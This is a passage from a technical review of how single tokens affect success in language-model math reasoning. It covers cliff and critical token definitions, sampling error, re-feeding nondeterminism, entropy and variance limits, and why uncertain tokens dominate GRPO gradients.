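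In one of their examples, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answers an AIME problem, and its success probability falls from 0.69 to 0.34. The standard error is 0.083, so the threshold is 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.083 = 0.236, and the fall of 0.35 exceeds it. Later in the same answer, the success probability falls again, from 0.44 to 0.16. The model then writes "But wait" and corrects its arithmetic. Its success probability rises to 0.80, and it goes on to reach the right answer. Neither cliff token is the arithmetic mistake itself.

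The study covered seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model gave one answer to each of 230 problems: 100 from GSM1K (a newer set of grade-school problems), 100 from MATH and 30 from AIME 2025. Estimating the success probabilities for these 1,610 answers took 4,047 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors, with an average of about half an hour for a GSM1K answer and seven and a half hours for an AIME answer. Ko and colleagues found 709 cliff tokens, spread over 358 answers. Raising the extra 0.1 in the formula to 0.2 reduces the count to 202.

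To test whether cliff tokens cause failures, the researchers took the wrong answers that contained at least one and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first one in each. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the model was right 60 per cent of the time from just before the cliff token and 23 per cent from just after it. Only 21 answers were tested, but the 95 per cent interval for the gap is 23 to 50 percentage points, so the effect is unlikely to be chance. The token made failure much more likely but not certain. In 64 attempts from just after the cliff, the model found the right answer at least once for 86 per cent of the problems.

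Using new continuations was important because the tokens had qualified as cliffs by showing a large estimated fall in success rate, and some of those estimates will have been large by luck. The new measurements suggest that this happened often. A token needed an estimated fall of at least 0.18 to qualify, but when Ko and colleagues measured again, the average fall was below 0.18 in 10 of the 19 combinations of model and dataset that had any cliffs to test. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM1K, the success rate was 0.38 before the cliff and 0.36 after it, although this was based on only four answers. For the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH, the average fall was 0.13 across 21 answers.

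Some false cliffs are expected because the threshold is applied to each token separately. Where the true success probability stays at 0.5, the rule reports a cliff by chance at about three tokens in a thousand, so an answer with 300 such tokens will contain about one false cliff on average. In Ko and colleagues' results, 9 to 48 per cent of cliff tokens, depending on the model, had a probability above 0.99. By the averaging rule, the true success probability can't fall by more than 0.01 at those tokens. The Llama-3.1-8B results are still good evidence that a single token can ruin an answer, but 709 is probably well above the number of real cliffs.

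Nearly half of the 358 answers with a cliff token contained more than one, and 32.4 per cent still ended correctly. This share was higher for larger models, at 51.5 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 27.6 per cent for the 0.6-billion-parameter one. Ko and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at correcting themselves. However, some of the apparent recoveries may be answers in which the cliff was a false positive.

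They also tested a version that used less compute by estimating the success probability only at the ends of fixed blocks. It found 41 per cent of the cliffs with blocks of four tokens and 35 per cent with blocks of 32. They think the success probability often recovers within a block, which would also be a problem for the search that Abdin and colleagues use. But sampling error would produce the same pattern. If one estimate is too low by chance, the curve falls and then immediately rebounds, and a block that spans both shows no cliff.

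Cliffs also occur only when the model has some chance of solving the problem. On the AIME problems, Llama-3.2-1B gave 30 wrong answers in which the success probability never reached 0.05, and none of them contained a cliff. Resampling along the text of such answers can't show where the model went wrong, because it had almost no chance of solving the problem from any of those positions.

### Three meanings of "critical token"

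Besides the definition from Lin and colleagues, at least two others are in use. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, compares the token that the model wrote with the next likeliest alternative at the same position, and counts the position as critical if the choice changes the success rate by at least 0.5 in either direction. As Matteson describes it, a 2025 fine-tuning method from Ruan and colleagues identifies critical tokens by forcing alternative tokens into the text and regenerating the rest. The related terms differ just as much:

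| Term | What the researchers compare | Cut-off | Continuations per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical token, Lin and colleagues | Success after this token and after all later ones | 0 after this token, below 5% after later ones | 64 |
| Forking token, Bigelow and colleagues | Final answers along the text, or after alternative tokens | A statistical break, or a distance above 0.6 | 30 per alternative |
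| Pivotal token, Abdin and colleagues | Success before and after the token, rise or fall | 0.2 in their example | 529 in their example |
| Cliff token, Ko and colleagues | Success before and after the token, fall only | 0.18 to 0.24 | 64 |
| Critical token, Matteson | Success after this token and after the runner-up | 0.5 | 1 to 16 |

The fall from 0.69 to 0.34 in the AIME answer, for example, makes its token a cliff token, and a pivotal token at a cut-off of 0.2. It isn't a critical token by Lin and colleagues' definition, because the model could still succeed afterwards, and the answer ended correctly. Results about critical tokens in one study therefore may not hold for critical tokens in another.

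Ko and colleagues found that resampling from just before the first cliff token corrected more wrong answers than resampling from just before the critical token in 18 of 19 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the success rate was 0.43 for the cliff token and 0.12 for the critical token, counting an answer without the relevant token as a failure. Most of this difference follows from how the two tokens are defined. A token can only be a cliff if the estimated success probability before it is at least 0.18, whereas the critical token may come after that probability has already declined for a long time.

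### Re-feeding a prefix doesn't restore the model's exact state

All of these methods need to restart the model in the middle of an answer. The usual way is re-feeding, which means submitting the question and the partial answer as a new prompt. This assumes that the model returns to the state it was in when it first wrote that text. Kazemnejad and colleagues make this assumption explicitly in *VinePPO*, but Matteson tested it and found that it is only approximately true. A model that is writing an answer stores its internal activations for the earlier tokens and reuses them. When it reads the same tokens as a new prompt, those activations are recomputed with the additions in a different order, which changes the rounding errors and slightly shifts the next-token probabilities. Where two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one the model writes, and the text that follows can then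 diverge from the original.

Matteson measured the effect on GSM8K problems with three models of about 4 to 7 billion parameters. The test positions were ones where the likeliest token was less than e (about 2.7) times as likely as the runner-up. At each position, Matteson sampled between 1 and 16 continuations from the token that the model had written and the same number from the runner-up, and took the difference in success rate as the token's credit. There were three passes with the same random seeds:

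- continuing from the stored activations
- doing exactly the same again
- re-feeding the text

Repeating the exact pass shows how much the estimates vary without re-feeding. In the main configuration, with 636 usable positions and four continuations per token, re-feeding changed whether the credit was positive, negative or zero at 33.8 per cent of positions, compared with 15.1 per cent for the repeat. Across six configurations, the rate was 14 to 28 percentage points higher for re-feeding than for the repeat.

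Most of these changes were between zero and a small positive or negative credit. Credit switched between positive and negative at no more than 6.2 per cent of positions. The errors showed no clear bias, so averages over many tokens are mostly reliable. Re-feeding has roughly the same effect as replacing some of the sampled continuations. This matters when there are few of them, because with four continuations a single different outcome changes the success rate by 0.25.

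This matters more for methods that select individual tokens. Matteson selected the tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction, once from the stored activations and once by re-feeding. The overlap between the two sets, measured as the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either, was 0.34 to 0.90 depending on the configuration. Two passes from the stored activations overlapped by only 0.63 to 0.96, so part of the selection wasn't reproducible even without re-feeding.

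The problem can be fixed with software that does its arithmetic in the same order however it receives the text. When Matteson repeated the test with such software, all three passes gave identical results at all 395 positions. Matteson recommends either using such software or continuing from the stored activations, and also reporting how much two identical passes disagree. Nobody has measured the effect with the 64 continuations that Lin and colleagues and Ko and colleagues used. It is probably smaller with 64, since the overlap between the two selections rose from 0.68 with four continuations to 0.90 with sixteen.

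## How far uncertain tokens and consequential tokens coincide

If the uncertain tokens were also the consequential ones, entropy could replace resampling, which takes far more compute, and the forking tokens that Wang and colleagues describe would be real decision points. A token that the model was nearly certain to write can't have changed the success probability by much, and the changes along an answer have a limited total, however long the answer is. Within these mathematical limits, how far the two kinds of token coincide has to be measured, and the measurements so far are noisy.

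### The limit on a single token

The limit comes from the averaging rule, which makes the success probability before a token a weighted average of those after it. Suppose the model writes a token that had probability q. Call the success probability before it P_{t−1} and after it P_t, and let R be the average success probability over all the alternatives. Then

$$P_{t-1} = q\,P_t + (1-q)\,R \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P_{t-1} - P_t = (1-q)\,(R - P_t)$$

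R and P_t both lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1 and the fall is at most 1 − q. The same limit holds for a rise. For example, a token with probability 0.6 can change the success probability by at most 0.4.

This limit applies to the token the model wrote, not to the position. If one token has probability 0.99, the model still writes a different one about one time in a hundred, and that rare token can lower the success probability by as much as 0.99. A low-entropy position may therefore still produce a large drop, but only rarely.

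Less probable tokens can change the outcome more, because 1 − q grows as q shrinks. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that the least probable 1 per cent of tokens often included "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", while the 1 per cent with the highest entropy were mostly mathematical terms such as "sqrt" and "times", or formatting such as line breaks. Wang and colleagues instead found connectives at the top of their entropy ranking, perhaps because they averaged each word's entropy over all its occurrences. Neither comparison measured whether the words changed the outcome.

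The limit also does not measure how much better one alternative is than another. If the choice is between two tokens with probabilities q and 1 − q, and their success probabilities differ by g, the average squared change in success probability at that position is q(1 − q)g². With g = 0.1, this is 0.0025 for an even choice and about 0.0001 for a 99/1 choice. High entropy makes a large change possible on an ordinary draw, but g may still be zero.

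### Entropy as a ceiling on credit

He and colleagues prove an information-theoretic version of this limit. They define a token's credit in hindsight, by comparing the probability the model gave it with its probability among answers that turned out right, or among those that turned out wrong. Suppose the model chooses evenly between two tokens, and the success probability is 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The better token then appears in nine tenths of the successful answers. Its probability is 0.9 in hindsight against 0.5 beforehand, a ratio of 1.8, so training should raise the token's probability.

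The average size of this shift, over both outcomes, equals the mutual information between the next token and the reward. Mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another, and it can't exceed the entropy of either. Token entropy is therefore a ceiling on the credit at a position. He and colleagues are explicit that it isn't an estimate of that credit, and they list this among the limitations of the training method they build on it. A few worked cases show how far the credit can lie below the ceiling:

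| Choice at the position | Success probability after each option | Token entropy (nats) | Information about the outcome (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equally likely connectives | 0.5 after all five | 1.609 | 0 |
| Two tokens, 50/50 | 0.535 or 0.465 | 0.693 | 0.0025 |
| Two tokens, 50/50 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| Two tokens, 50/50 | 1 or 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Two tokens, 99/1 | 0.5 after the likely one, 0 after the other | 0.056 | 0.0069 |

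The 99/1 choice has about a twelfth of the entropy of the even choice with a 7-point gap, but it carries nearly three times as much information about the outcome. Ranking these positions by entropy would put the less informative one first.

The total information that an answer's tokens give about its outcome is also limited. On average, it equals the uncertainty about the outcome at the start, which is at most 0.693 nats (one bit) if the outcome is either right or wrong. An answer of 10,000 tokens has about 2,000 forking tokens by Wang and colleagues' threshold, each with an entropy above 0.672 nats, so their entropies add up to more than 1,340 nats. Less than 1/1,900 of that can concern whether the answer will be right. The rest is uncertainty about wording, the order of steps, or which of several routes that succeed equally often to take.

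### A limited budget of change

The averaging rule also makes the success probability a martingale, which means that its expected value after the next token always equals its current value. The probability may still rise or fall along any one answer.

Let p be the success probability for the bare question. By the end of the answer it has become 1, which happens with probability p, or 0, which happens with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance between start and end is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). That distance is also the sum of the changes at every token. Squaring the sum gives the squared changes plus the products of every pair of changes. The products average to zero, because whatever the earlier change was, the later one has an expected value of zero. Only the squares remain:

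$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (P_t - P_{t-1})^2\right] = p(1-p) \le 0.25$$

The number of tokens, T, doesn't appear on the right-hand side. For the earlier group of eight answers with three correct, p is 0.375 and the total is 0.234, which equals the variance of that group's rewards.

A token that changes the success probability by 0.1 uses 0.01 of this budget, so an answer can contain at most 25 such tokens on average. A change of 0.2 uses 0.04, which limits the average to 6. Easier and harder questions allow fewer. At a success probability of 0.9 or 0.1, the budget is 0.09, enough for nine changes of 0.1 or two of 0.2. A single answer may exceed these averages if its success probability repeatedly falls and recovers, but at most a quarter of answers can contain 100 or more changes of 0.1.

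Some of the sparsity that resampling studies report is therefore guaranteed. Any random process that ends in right or wrong has, on average, only a handful of steps that change the success probability by 0.2 or more, so finding only a handful of such tokens in a 10,000-token answer isn't a discovery about reasoning. The remaining changes can be distributed very differently. One program might toss a single coin that decides the outcome and then write 10,000 words of filler. Another might toss 10,001 coins and succeed if most come up heads, in which case the first toss changes the success probability by only about 0.004. The expected squared changes in success probability add up to exactly 0.25 in both programs, but the first makes one jump and the second takes thousands of mostly tiny steps. Where a model's reasoning lies between these extremes is still an open question.

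Rises and falls in success probability balance out across all runs, but not among runs that end correctly. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), which estimates success probabilities from 128 continuations, proves that among correct runs the expected success probability after the next token is never lower than before it. The proof uses Bayes's rule. Tokens that are more common in successful runs raise the estimate, and successful runs contain more of them. The expected rise equals the average squared change divided by the current success probability. If two tokens are equally likely, their success probabilities differ by 7 percentage points, and the current success probability is 0.5, the expected rise is about 0.25 percentage points. A correct answer will therefore tend to show steady progress even if no single token made much difference.

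The budget is hard to check directly because the sampling error is many times larger. With 64 continuations per estimate and a success probability of 0.5, estimates at neighbouring tokens have an average squared difference of 0.0078 even if the true probability has not changed. Over 1,000 tokens that adds up to 7.8, about thirty times the largest possible true total. The estimated curve is therefore far more jagged than the true one can be.

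### Measured gaps at 500 uncertain positions

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, measured the consequences of uncertain choices more directly than earlier work by comparing the tokens a model might plausibly have written at the same position, instead of following one answer from token to token.

The researchers' main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B and 500 mathematics problems that the model had solved in two to six of eight attempts. They excluded easier and harder problems because nearly every token in those problems leads to the same result. From one answer to each problem, they picked a position at random among the most uncertain 5 per cent. For four problems, they used a slightly less uncertain position. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the ten most likely tokens, and considered only the first 8,000 tokens, leaving out the first and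 last 100 tokens of the reasoning. At each position they took every token with a probability of at least 1 per cent, 5.4 on average, and sampled 128 continuations after each, for a total of 347,520.

The gap between the best and worst candidates averaged 7.3 percentage points and was at most 14.1 points at 90% of positions. It reached 8 points at only 199 of the 500 positions and 10 points at 152. At 40 positions, the estimates didn't differ. The average gap stayed between about 6 and 8 points throughout the first 8,000 tokens, with no clear trend. It was slightly larger in answers that ended wrong (7.8 points) than in those that ended right (6.7 points).

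The true gaps are probably smaller, because picking the best and worst of several noisy estimates exaggerates the difference between them. An estimate from 128 continuations has a standard error of 4.4 points when the success probability is 0.5. With five equally good candidates, the highest estimate would still exceed the lowest by about 10 points on average, and by at least 8 points about 70% of the time. At a success probability of 0.9, noise alone would produce an average gap of about 6 points. The reported average gap of 7.3 points falls between these two averages.

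Yang and colleagues tested whether noise alone could explain the differences among candidates' estimated success rates. They simulated the experiment 5,000 times, assuming that all candidates at a position had the same success probability, and computed how much the estimates varied among candidates, averaged over all positions. Every simulation gave less variation than the real data, so the chance of such a result under pure noise is below 1 in 5,000. Some candidates at some positions really are better than others. But the test doesn't measure how much better, and with 500 positions it could detect differences even if the average gap were well below 7 points.

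They also report that for every pair of candidates with an estimated gap of at least 8 points, the candidate with the higher estimate is actually better with a probability above 0.9. That figure is too high for two reasons. The calculation considers each pair separately, but five candidates form ten pairs, so some will look far apart by luck. It also starts by assuming that the two success probabilities are unrelated, although two plausible next words in the same sentence are likely to have similar chances of success.

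Comparing the top 5 per cent of positions by entropy with those just below gives no sign that higher entropy brings larger gaps. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement on the same 500 answers at positions between the 85th and 95th percentiles of entropy. A randomly chosen candidate there fell short of the best one by 2.75 points on average, compared with 3.55 points in the top 5 per cent. But those positions had only 3.4 candidates on average, compared with 5.4 in the top 5 per cent, and the best of five noisy estimates tends to exceed their average by more than the best of three does. The different numbers of candidates would produce a difference of about this size even if the choice of token mattered equally in both groups.

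The probability that the model gave a candidate was almost useless for predicting its success. When two candidates differed by at least 8 points, probability scored 50.9 at identifying the better one in the main experiment and 48.2 in the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, where 50 is chance. A linear predictor using the model's internal activations after each candidate scored 58.7, though this may be slightly too high because it is the best of many configurations.

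Yang and colleagues then used such a predictor to choose tokens at up to 64 uncertain positions per answer on 100 held-out problems. The success rate was 54.5 per cent, compared with 50.2 per cent for normal sampling, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference was 0.6 to 8.3 points. Always taking the most likely token, or picking at random among the plausible ones, did not detectably change the success rate. The gain from the predictor confirms that the choices differ in value, but it amounts to less than a tenth of a point per choice when spread over 64 choices.

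#### What a 7-point fork uses up

Suppose, generously, that a typical fork is an even choice between two tokens whose true success probabilities differ by 7 points. If the success probability is 0.5 before the choice, it is 0.535 or 0.465 afterwards, a squared change of 0.035², or about 0.0012. The squared changes in an answer can total at most 0.25 on average, which leaves room for about 200 such forks, none of which would count as pivotal or as a cliff.

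A 10,000-token answer can't contain 2,000 forking tokens with gaps of 7 points each. If all 2,000 were 50/50 choices of equal importance, each could have a gap of at most 2.2 points. Even 500 such tokens, the top 5 per cent, would exceed the variance budget more than twofold with gaps of 7 points. Either the true gaps are smaller, or they are unevenly spread, or the choices are lopsided, and all of these are likely to be true to some extent. Yang and colleagues' figures are therefore consistent with uncertain tokens mattering a little on average. The figures don't exclude a few large jumps, because Yang and colleagues looked at only one position per answer and would usually miss a rare jump.

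### Cliffs where the model had no doubt

The cliff tokens that Ko and colleagues found by resampling allow a check in the opposite direction, from measured consequences to the model's uncertainty. They sorted the 709 tokens into three types, using an entropy of 0.0561 nats as the boundary. This is the entropy of a 99/1 choice between two tokens, and any position below it must have a token with a probability above 0.99.

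- A deterministic cliff is the model's likeliest token, at a position below the boundary.
- An uncertain cliff is also the likeliest token, at a position above the boundary.
- A sampled-off cliff is a less likely token that the sampler happened to draw, at a position above the boundary.

Six cliffs fit none of these types and were left out. In Qwen3-8B, 47.9 per cent of the cliff tokens were deterministic, 34.4 per cent uncertain and 17.7 per cent sampled-off. In Llama-3.2-1B, the shares were 9.0, 28.8 and 62.2 per cent.

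Sampled-off cliffs are what one would expect from the limit on single tokens. They made up 62.2 per cent of Llama-3.2-1B's cliffs but only 3.6 per cent of all its tokens. In the three models for which Ko and colleagues report it, the average probability of a sampled-off cliff token was between 20 and 29 per cent, low enough to allow the success probability to fall by at least 0.7. When they replaced all 17 sampled-off cliffs in Qwen3-8B with the model's most likely token, the success probability rose in 15 cases. Uncertainty and consequence coincide at these cliffs. But the boundary is far below Wang and colleagues' 0.672, and about a quarter of Llama-3.2-1B's tokens lie above it. The model had fewer than one cliff for every two answers, so almost none of its uncertain tokens were cliffs.

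The same limit, however, rules out deterministic cliffs, because it allows them a fall of at most 0.01 and a cliff requires 0.18. Ko and colleagues report an average probability of 99.9 per cent for these tokens in the three models they examined, which reduces the possible fall to about 0.001.

The sampling settings make the case stronger for the Qwen models. Ko and colleagues sampled from them with a top-p cut-off of 0.8, which keeps only the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.8. The model is therefore certain to write any token with a probability above 0.8. Ko and colleagues also tried a looser entropy boundary of 0.325 nats, below which the most likely token must have a probability above 0.9. By that boundary, 54 of Qwen3-8B's 96 cliffs (56.2 per cent) were deterministic. For those 54, resampling before the token and resampling after it are the same experiment, so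 the measured fall must come from sampling error or from the small rounding effects of re-feeding. The argument is less certain for the Llama and Gemma models. Two of them produced the six unclassified cliffs, each an improbable token that the reported cut-off should have prevented the model from writing. The recorded probabilities evidently don't match the sampler's exactly there, so the limit of 0.01 is safer to use.

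Sampling error could easily produce this many deterministic cliffs. Where the success probability stays at 0.5, it falsely flags about three tokens in a thousand, so about 15,000 near-certain tokens would be enough to produce Qwen3-8B's 46 deterministic cliffs. Since 69.1 per cent of the model's tokens are near-certain, about 21,500 tokens of text would contain that many, or fourteen answers of 1,500 tokens. The model wrote 230 answers, 130 of them to problems from MATH and AIME.

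The deterministic cliffs also allow a rough estimate of how many cliffs are false overall. Noise in the estimates doesn't depend on how certain the model was of the next token. If false cliffs are equally common among all tokens, near-certain tokens should account for 69.1 per cent of Qwen3-8B's false cliffs, because they make up 69.1 per cent of its tokens. They account for 47.9 per cent of all its cliffs, and all of those are false. False cliffs would then make up 47.9 / 69.1, or 69 per cent, of all the cliffs found in that model.

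Ko and colleagues' second measurement, which used new continuations from either side of the first cliff in each answer, is an independent check. The last column of this table gives the average fall they found across correct and incorrect answers combined.

| Model | Near-certain tokens among cliffs | Near-certain tokens among all tokens | Implied share of false cliffs | Average fall when measured again |
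|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 69.1% | 69% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% | 73.9% | 60% | 0.10 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2% | 77.6% | 58% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% | 64.3% | 46% | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 66.8% | 33% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8% | 73.5% | 23% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% | 74.3% | 12% | 0.26 |

The models with the highest implied share of false cliffs also had the smallest falls when measured again, and the models' order is almost the same in both columns. In Qwen3-8B's correct answers, the fall was 0.05 for the MATH problems and about zero for the others. Across all seven models, the estimate suggests that about 290 of the 709 cliffs are false. The figure is rough, because near-certain tokens may be more common in stretches where the success probability is close to 0 or 1 and false cliffs are rare. But most of the Llama cliffs appear to be real, and most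 of those in the larger Qwen models don't.

The paper's appendices don't resolve the problem. They vary the detection threshold and the entropy boundary, and they repeat the measurements for first cliffs without separating the three types. The replacement test covers only sampled-off cliffs. No appendix remeasures the deterministic cliffs on their own, although that is the obvious test and would need no new method.

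Ko and colleagues interpret the deterministic cliffs as a bias shared within a model family. At 44 of the 46 such positions in Qwen3-8B, the 0.6-billion-parameter version preferred the same token, and the larger model agreed at all 37 positions found in the smaller one. But if these are ordinary near-certain tokens, such as word endings or the next digit in a copied number, two related models would agree on them anyway. They also found that the deterministic share rises with model size in both families, and suggest that larger models fail less through unlucky draws and more through near-certain choices. Noise could also explain the rise, since larger models may have a middling success probability on more of the test problems, which is where false cliffs occur, or may have fewer real cliffs.

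### Confident errors

A model can still be confident and wrong. The limit on single tokens means only that resampling won't show such an error as a sudden fall in the success rate.

Suppose a model writes the same wrong digit in an arithmetic step 99 times in 100. The wrong digit always leads to a wrong answer, while the right digit would lead to a correct answer nine times in ten. The success probability before the digit is then 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. An experimenter who samples 64 continuations from each position will usually find zero or one correct answers before the digit and none after it. The curve of estimated success probability therefore looks flat, as if the model could never have solved the problem. But correcting that one digit, at a position with an entropy of only 0.056 nats, would raise the success probability from 0 to 0.9.

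This kind of error appears only if someone intervenes, for example by banning the token, as in the replacement test for critical tokens, or by supplying the correct one. Yang and colleagues' method wouldn't find it either, because they looked only at uncertain positions and only at candidates that were plausible under the model.

In *Beyond the Fork*, a 2025 blog post, University of Toronto computer science student Cui used a stronger model to look for confident errors. Cui calls these silent errors, meaning tokens where a small model has low entropy but a larger one strongly disagrees. Cui compared Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B across more than 300,000 tokens on the hardest problems in a MATH test set. A dense cluster of tokens combined near-zero entropy with strong disagreement, and wrong answers contained more of them than right ones.

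The result suggests that confident errors are common, but it doesn't establish that they cause the wrong answers. Cui ranked the tokens by disagreement divided by entropy, and the highest-ranked tokens included a fragment of formatting code and a bracket that opens a displayed formula. Two models with different training may disagree about these without either being wrong. "To" and "First" also ranked high, and Cui reads them as premature commitments to a line of reasoning. That may be right, but showing it would require generating continuations from the larger model's preferred token. Hard problems may also produce both more disagreement and more wrong answers, just as they may explain the association between "wait" and incorrect answers in the earlier comparison.

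Confident errors qualify Wang and colleagues' conclusion, from their training experiments, that low-entropy tokens contribute minimally to reasoning performance. Reinforcement learning can compare only the answers that the model samples. In the arithmetic example, about one in thirteen groups of eight answers would contain the right digit, and in the other groups the reward would not favor changing the digit. Training may therefore gain little from low-entropy tokens even when some of them cause the model to fail.

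## Why uncertain tokens dominate the policy gradient

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but the policy gradient multiplies that advantage by the gradient of the token's log-probability, which is much larger where the model is uncertain. This follows from how the model converts scores into probabilities, so it holds whether or not the uncertain choices affect the answer.

### The gradient of one sampled token

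At each position the model computes a raw score z_v for every token v in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The logarithm of the sampled token's probability is its own score minus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Raising any score z_v a little raises the logarithm of the sum in proportion to π_v. For a sampled token a, the derivative is therefore

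$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_a}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1-\pi_a & \text{if } v = a \\ -\pi_v & \text{if } v \neq a \end{cases}$$

He and colleagues get GRPO's gradient by multiplying the advantage A by the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to the scores, assuming the model has changed little since it wrote the answer. The sampled token's score changes in proportion to A(1 − π_a), and every other token's score in proportion to −Aπ_v. These changes sum to zero.

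Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model wrote the first one in a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.77. The push on its score is −0.77 × (1 − 0.6) = −0.31. The pushes on the other two are +0.23 and +0.08, so the penalty shifts probability to the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were. With the same advantage, the push on the sampled token's score would be only −0.0077 if its probability were 0.99.

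The squared size of the gradient is the sum of the squared derivatives, which is 1 − 2π_a + Σπ_v². The sampler draws token a with probability π_a, so on average the middle term becomes −2Σπ_v², and the mean squared size is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\left\lVert \nabla_z \log \pi_a \right\rVert^2\right] = 1-\sum_v \pi_v^2$$

For a 99/1 choice between two tokens, one minus the sum of the squared probabilities is 1 − 0.9801 − 0.0001 = 0.0198. For five equally likely tokens it is 1 − 5 × 0.04 = 0.8, about forty times as much.

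| Next-token probabilities | Token entropy (nats) | Mean squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.02 |
| 0.9, with 32 tokens sharing the rest | 0.672 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.673 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Five tokens at 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.80 |

Two positions with the same entropy may have quite different gradients, as the second and third rows show. But the mean squared gradient can't exceed the entropy, because −log π is never less than 1 − π.

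In the 99/1 case, the squared gradient also differs greatly between draws. It is 0.0002 when the model writes the likely token and 1.96 when it writes the unlikely one, so the rare draw supplies 99 per cent of the average.

In the census by Wang and colleagues, about half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, so their mean squared gradient is also below 0.01. If the forking tokens, a fifth of all tokens, have a mean squared gradient of 0.5, then in a typical 100 tokens the 20 forking tokens contribute 10 to the total squared gradient, while the 50 most certain tokens contribute less than 0.5. The average of 0.5 for forking tokens is an assumption, but any plausible value leaves a large imbalance.

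Uncertain tokens thus dominate the gradient by construction. A choice among five equally likely, interchangeable connectives produces a mean squared gradient of 0.8. A digit that the model gets wrong 99 times in 100 produces 0.02, even if only the digit affects the answer.

The same arithmetic weakens one piece of evidence for the importance of uncertain tokens. He et al. cite a token-scoring method by Deng et al. whose high-scoring tokens overlap with high-entropy positions by more than 90 per cent. If such a score depends on the size of a token's gradient, it automatically favours uncertain tokens, so the overlap isn't independent evidence that they matter.

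These formulas give the gradient for the scores, but training changes the model's parameters. The last layer computes the scores from activations, and its parameter gradient is the score gradient multiplied by those activations. The squared size of that parameter gradient is therefore the squared length of the score gradient times the squared length of the activation vector. Earlier layers have no formula this simple, but their gradient passes through the scores, so a position with a tiny score gradient usually has little effect on them either.

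### Signal and noise at a fork

A large gradient need not point in a useful direction. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either of two tokens, and its probability of success is 0.535 after one and 0.465 after the other. This gap of 7 percentage points is roughly the average that Yang and colleagues measured at uncertain positions, though sampling error probably inflates their figure.

The advantage is the reward minus a baseline of 0.5, so it is +0.5 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. The derivative of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to the better token's score is +0.5 if the model sampled the better token and −0.5 if it sampled the worse one. Each sampled answer therefore pushes the better token's score by either +0.25 or −0.25. The push is upward if the model sampled the better token and the answer is correct, or if it sampled the worse token and the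 answer is wrong. This happens 53.5 per cent of the time. The expected push is 0.535 × 0.25 − 0.465 × 0.25 = 0.0175, and the standard deviation of a single push is about 0.25.

Averaging over N answers from the same prefix divides the noise by √N. The noise falls to the size of the expected push when N is (0.25 / 0.0175)², or roughly 200. Even then, the average push has the wrong sign about one time in six. Reducing that rate to about one in forty takes 800 answers. Dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, scales the signal and the noise equally, so it doesn't help.

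Other choices give very different figures, where the baseline is always the success probability before the choice:

| Choice | Success probability after each option | Expected push | Noise in one sample | Samples needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 50/50 | 0.535 or 0.465 | 0.0175 | 0.25 | 200 |
| 50/50 | 0.5 after both | 0 | 0.25 | No number is enough |
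| 99/1 | 0.5 after the likely one, 0 after the other | 0.005 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 99/1 | 0.5 after the likely one, 0.43 after the other | 0.0007 | 0.05 | 5,200 |

The noise depends almost entirely on the model's uncertainty, while the signal also depends on the gap in success probability. A choice between two interchangeable words has no signal but as much noise as the fork with the 7-point gap. A near-certain position where the rare alternative is disastrous needs half as many samples as that fork, although its gradient is far smaller.

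At the 7-point fork, the mean squared push on the better token's score is 0.0625. The squared signal is 0.0003, about half a per cent of that. The rest is noise from everything else in the answer that affects whether it is right. Uncertain tokens therefore contribute most of the noise in the update as well as most of the gradient, and a training run that uses only the most uncertain fifth of tokens keeps nearly all of that noise.

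Two hundred answers will also almost never pass through the same prefix. Even 64 answers to one question diverge after a few uncertain tokens, so most prefixes occur only once. To learn anything about a typical fork, training has to pool evidence from different prefixes.

### Tokens that move the wrong way

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain how this pooling might work in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, where "critic-free" means without a value network, as in GRPO. They trained three Qwen models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, with eight answers to each question. They computed the log-probability of every token in the batch before and after one GRPO update. They called a token boosted if its log-probability rose by more than one millionth, suppressed if it fell by more than that, and stable otherwise.

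Cheng and colleagues found that nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their answer's advantage, which they call token flipping. If each token followed its own advantage, training would boost nearly all the tokens in correct answers and suppress nearly all those in wrong ones. But correct and wrong answers had very similar proportions of boosted and suppressed tokens, and the changes were of similar size. Token flipping largely disappeared when they trained on the correct answers alone, so it depends on having both kinds of answer in the same update.

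The explanation starts from the fact that all tokens share the same parameters, so a push on one token also moves others. For a small update, the change in the log-probability of token j is approximately

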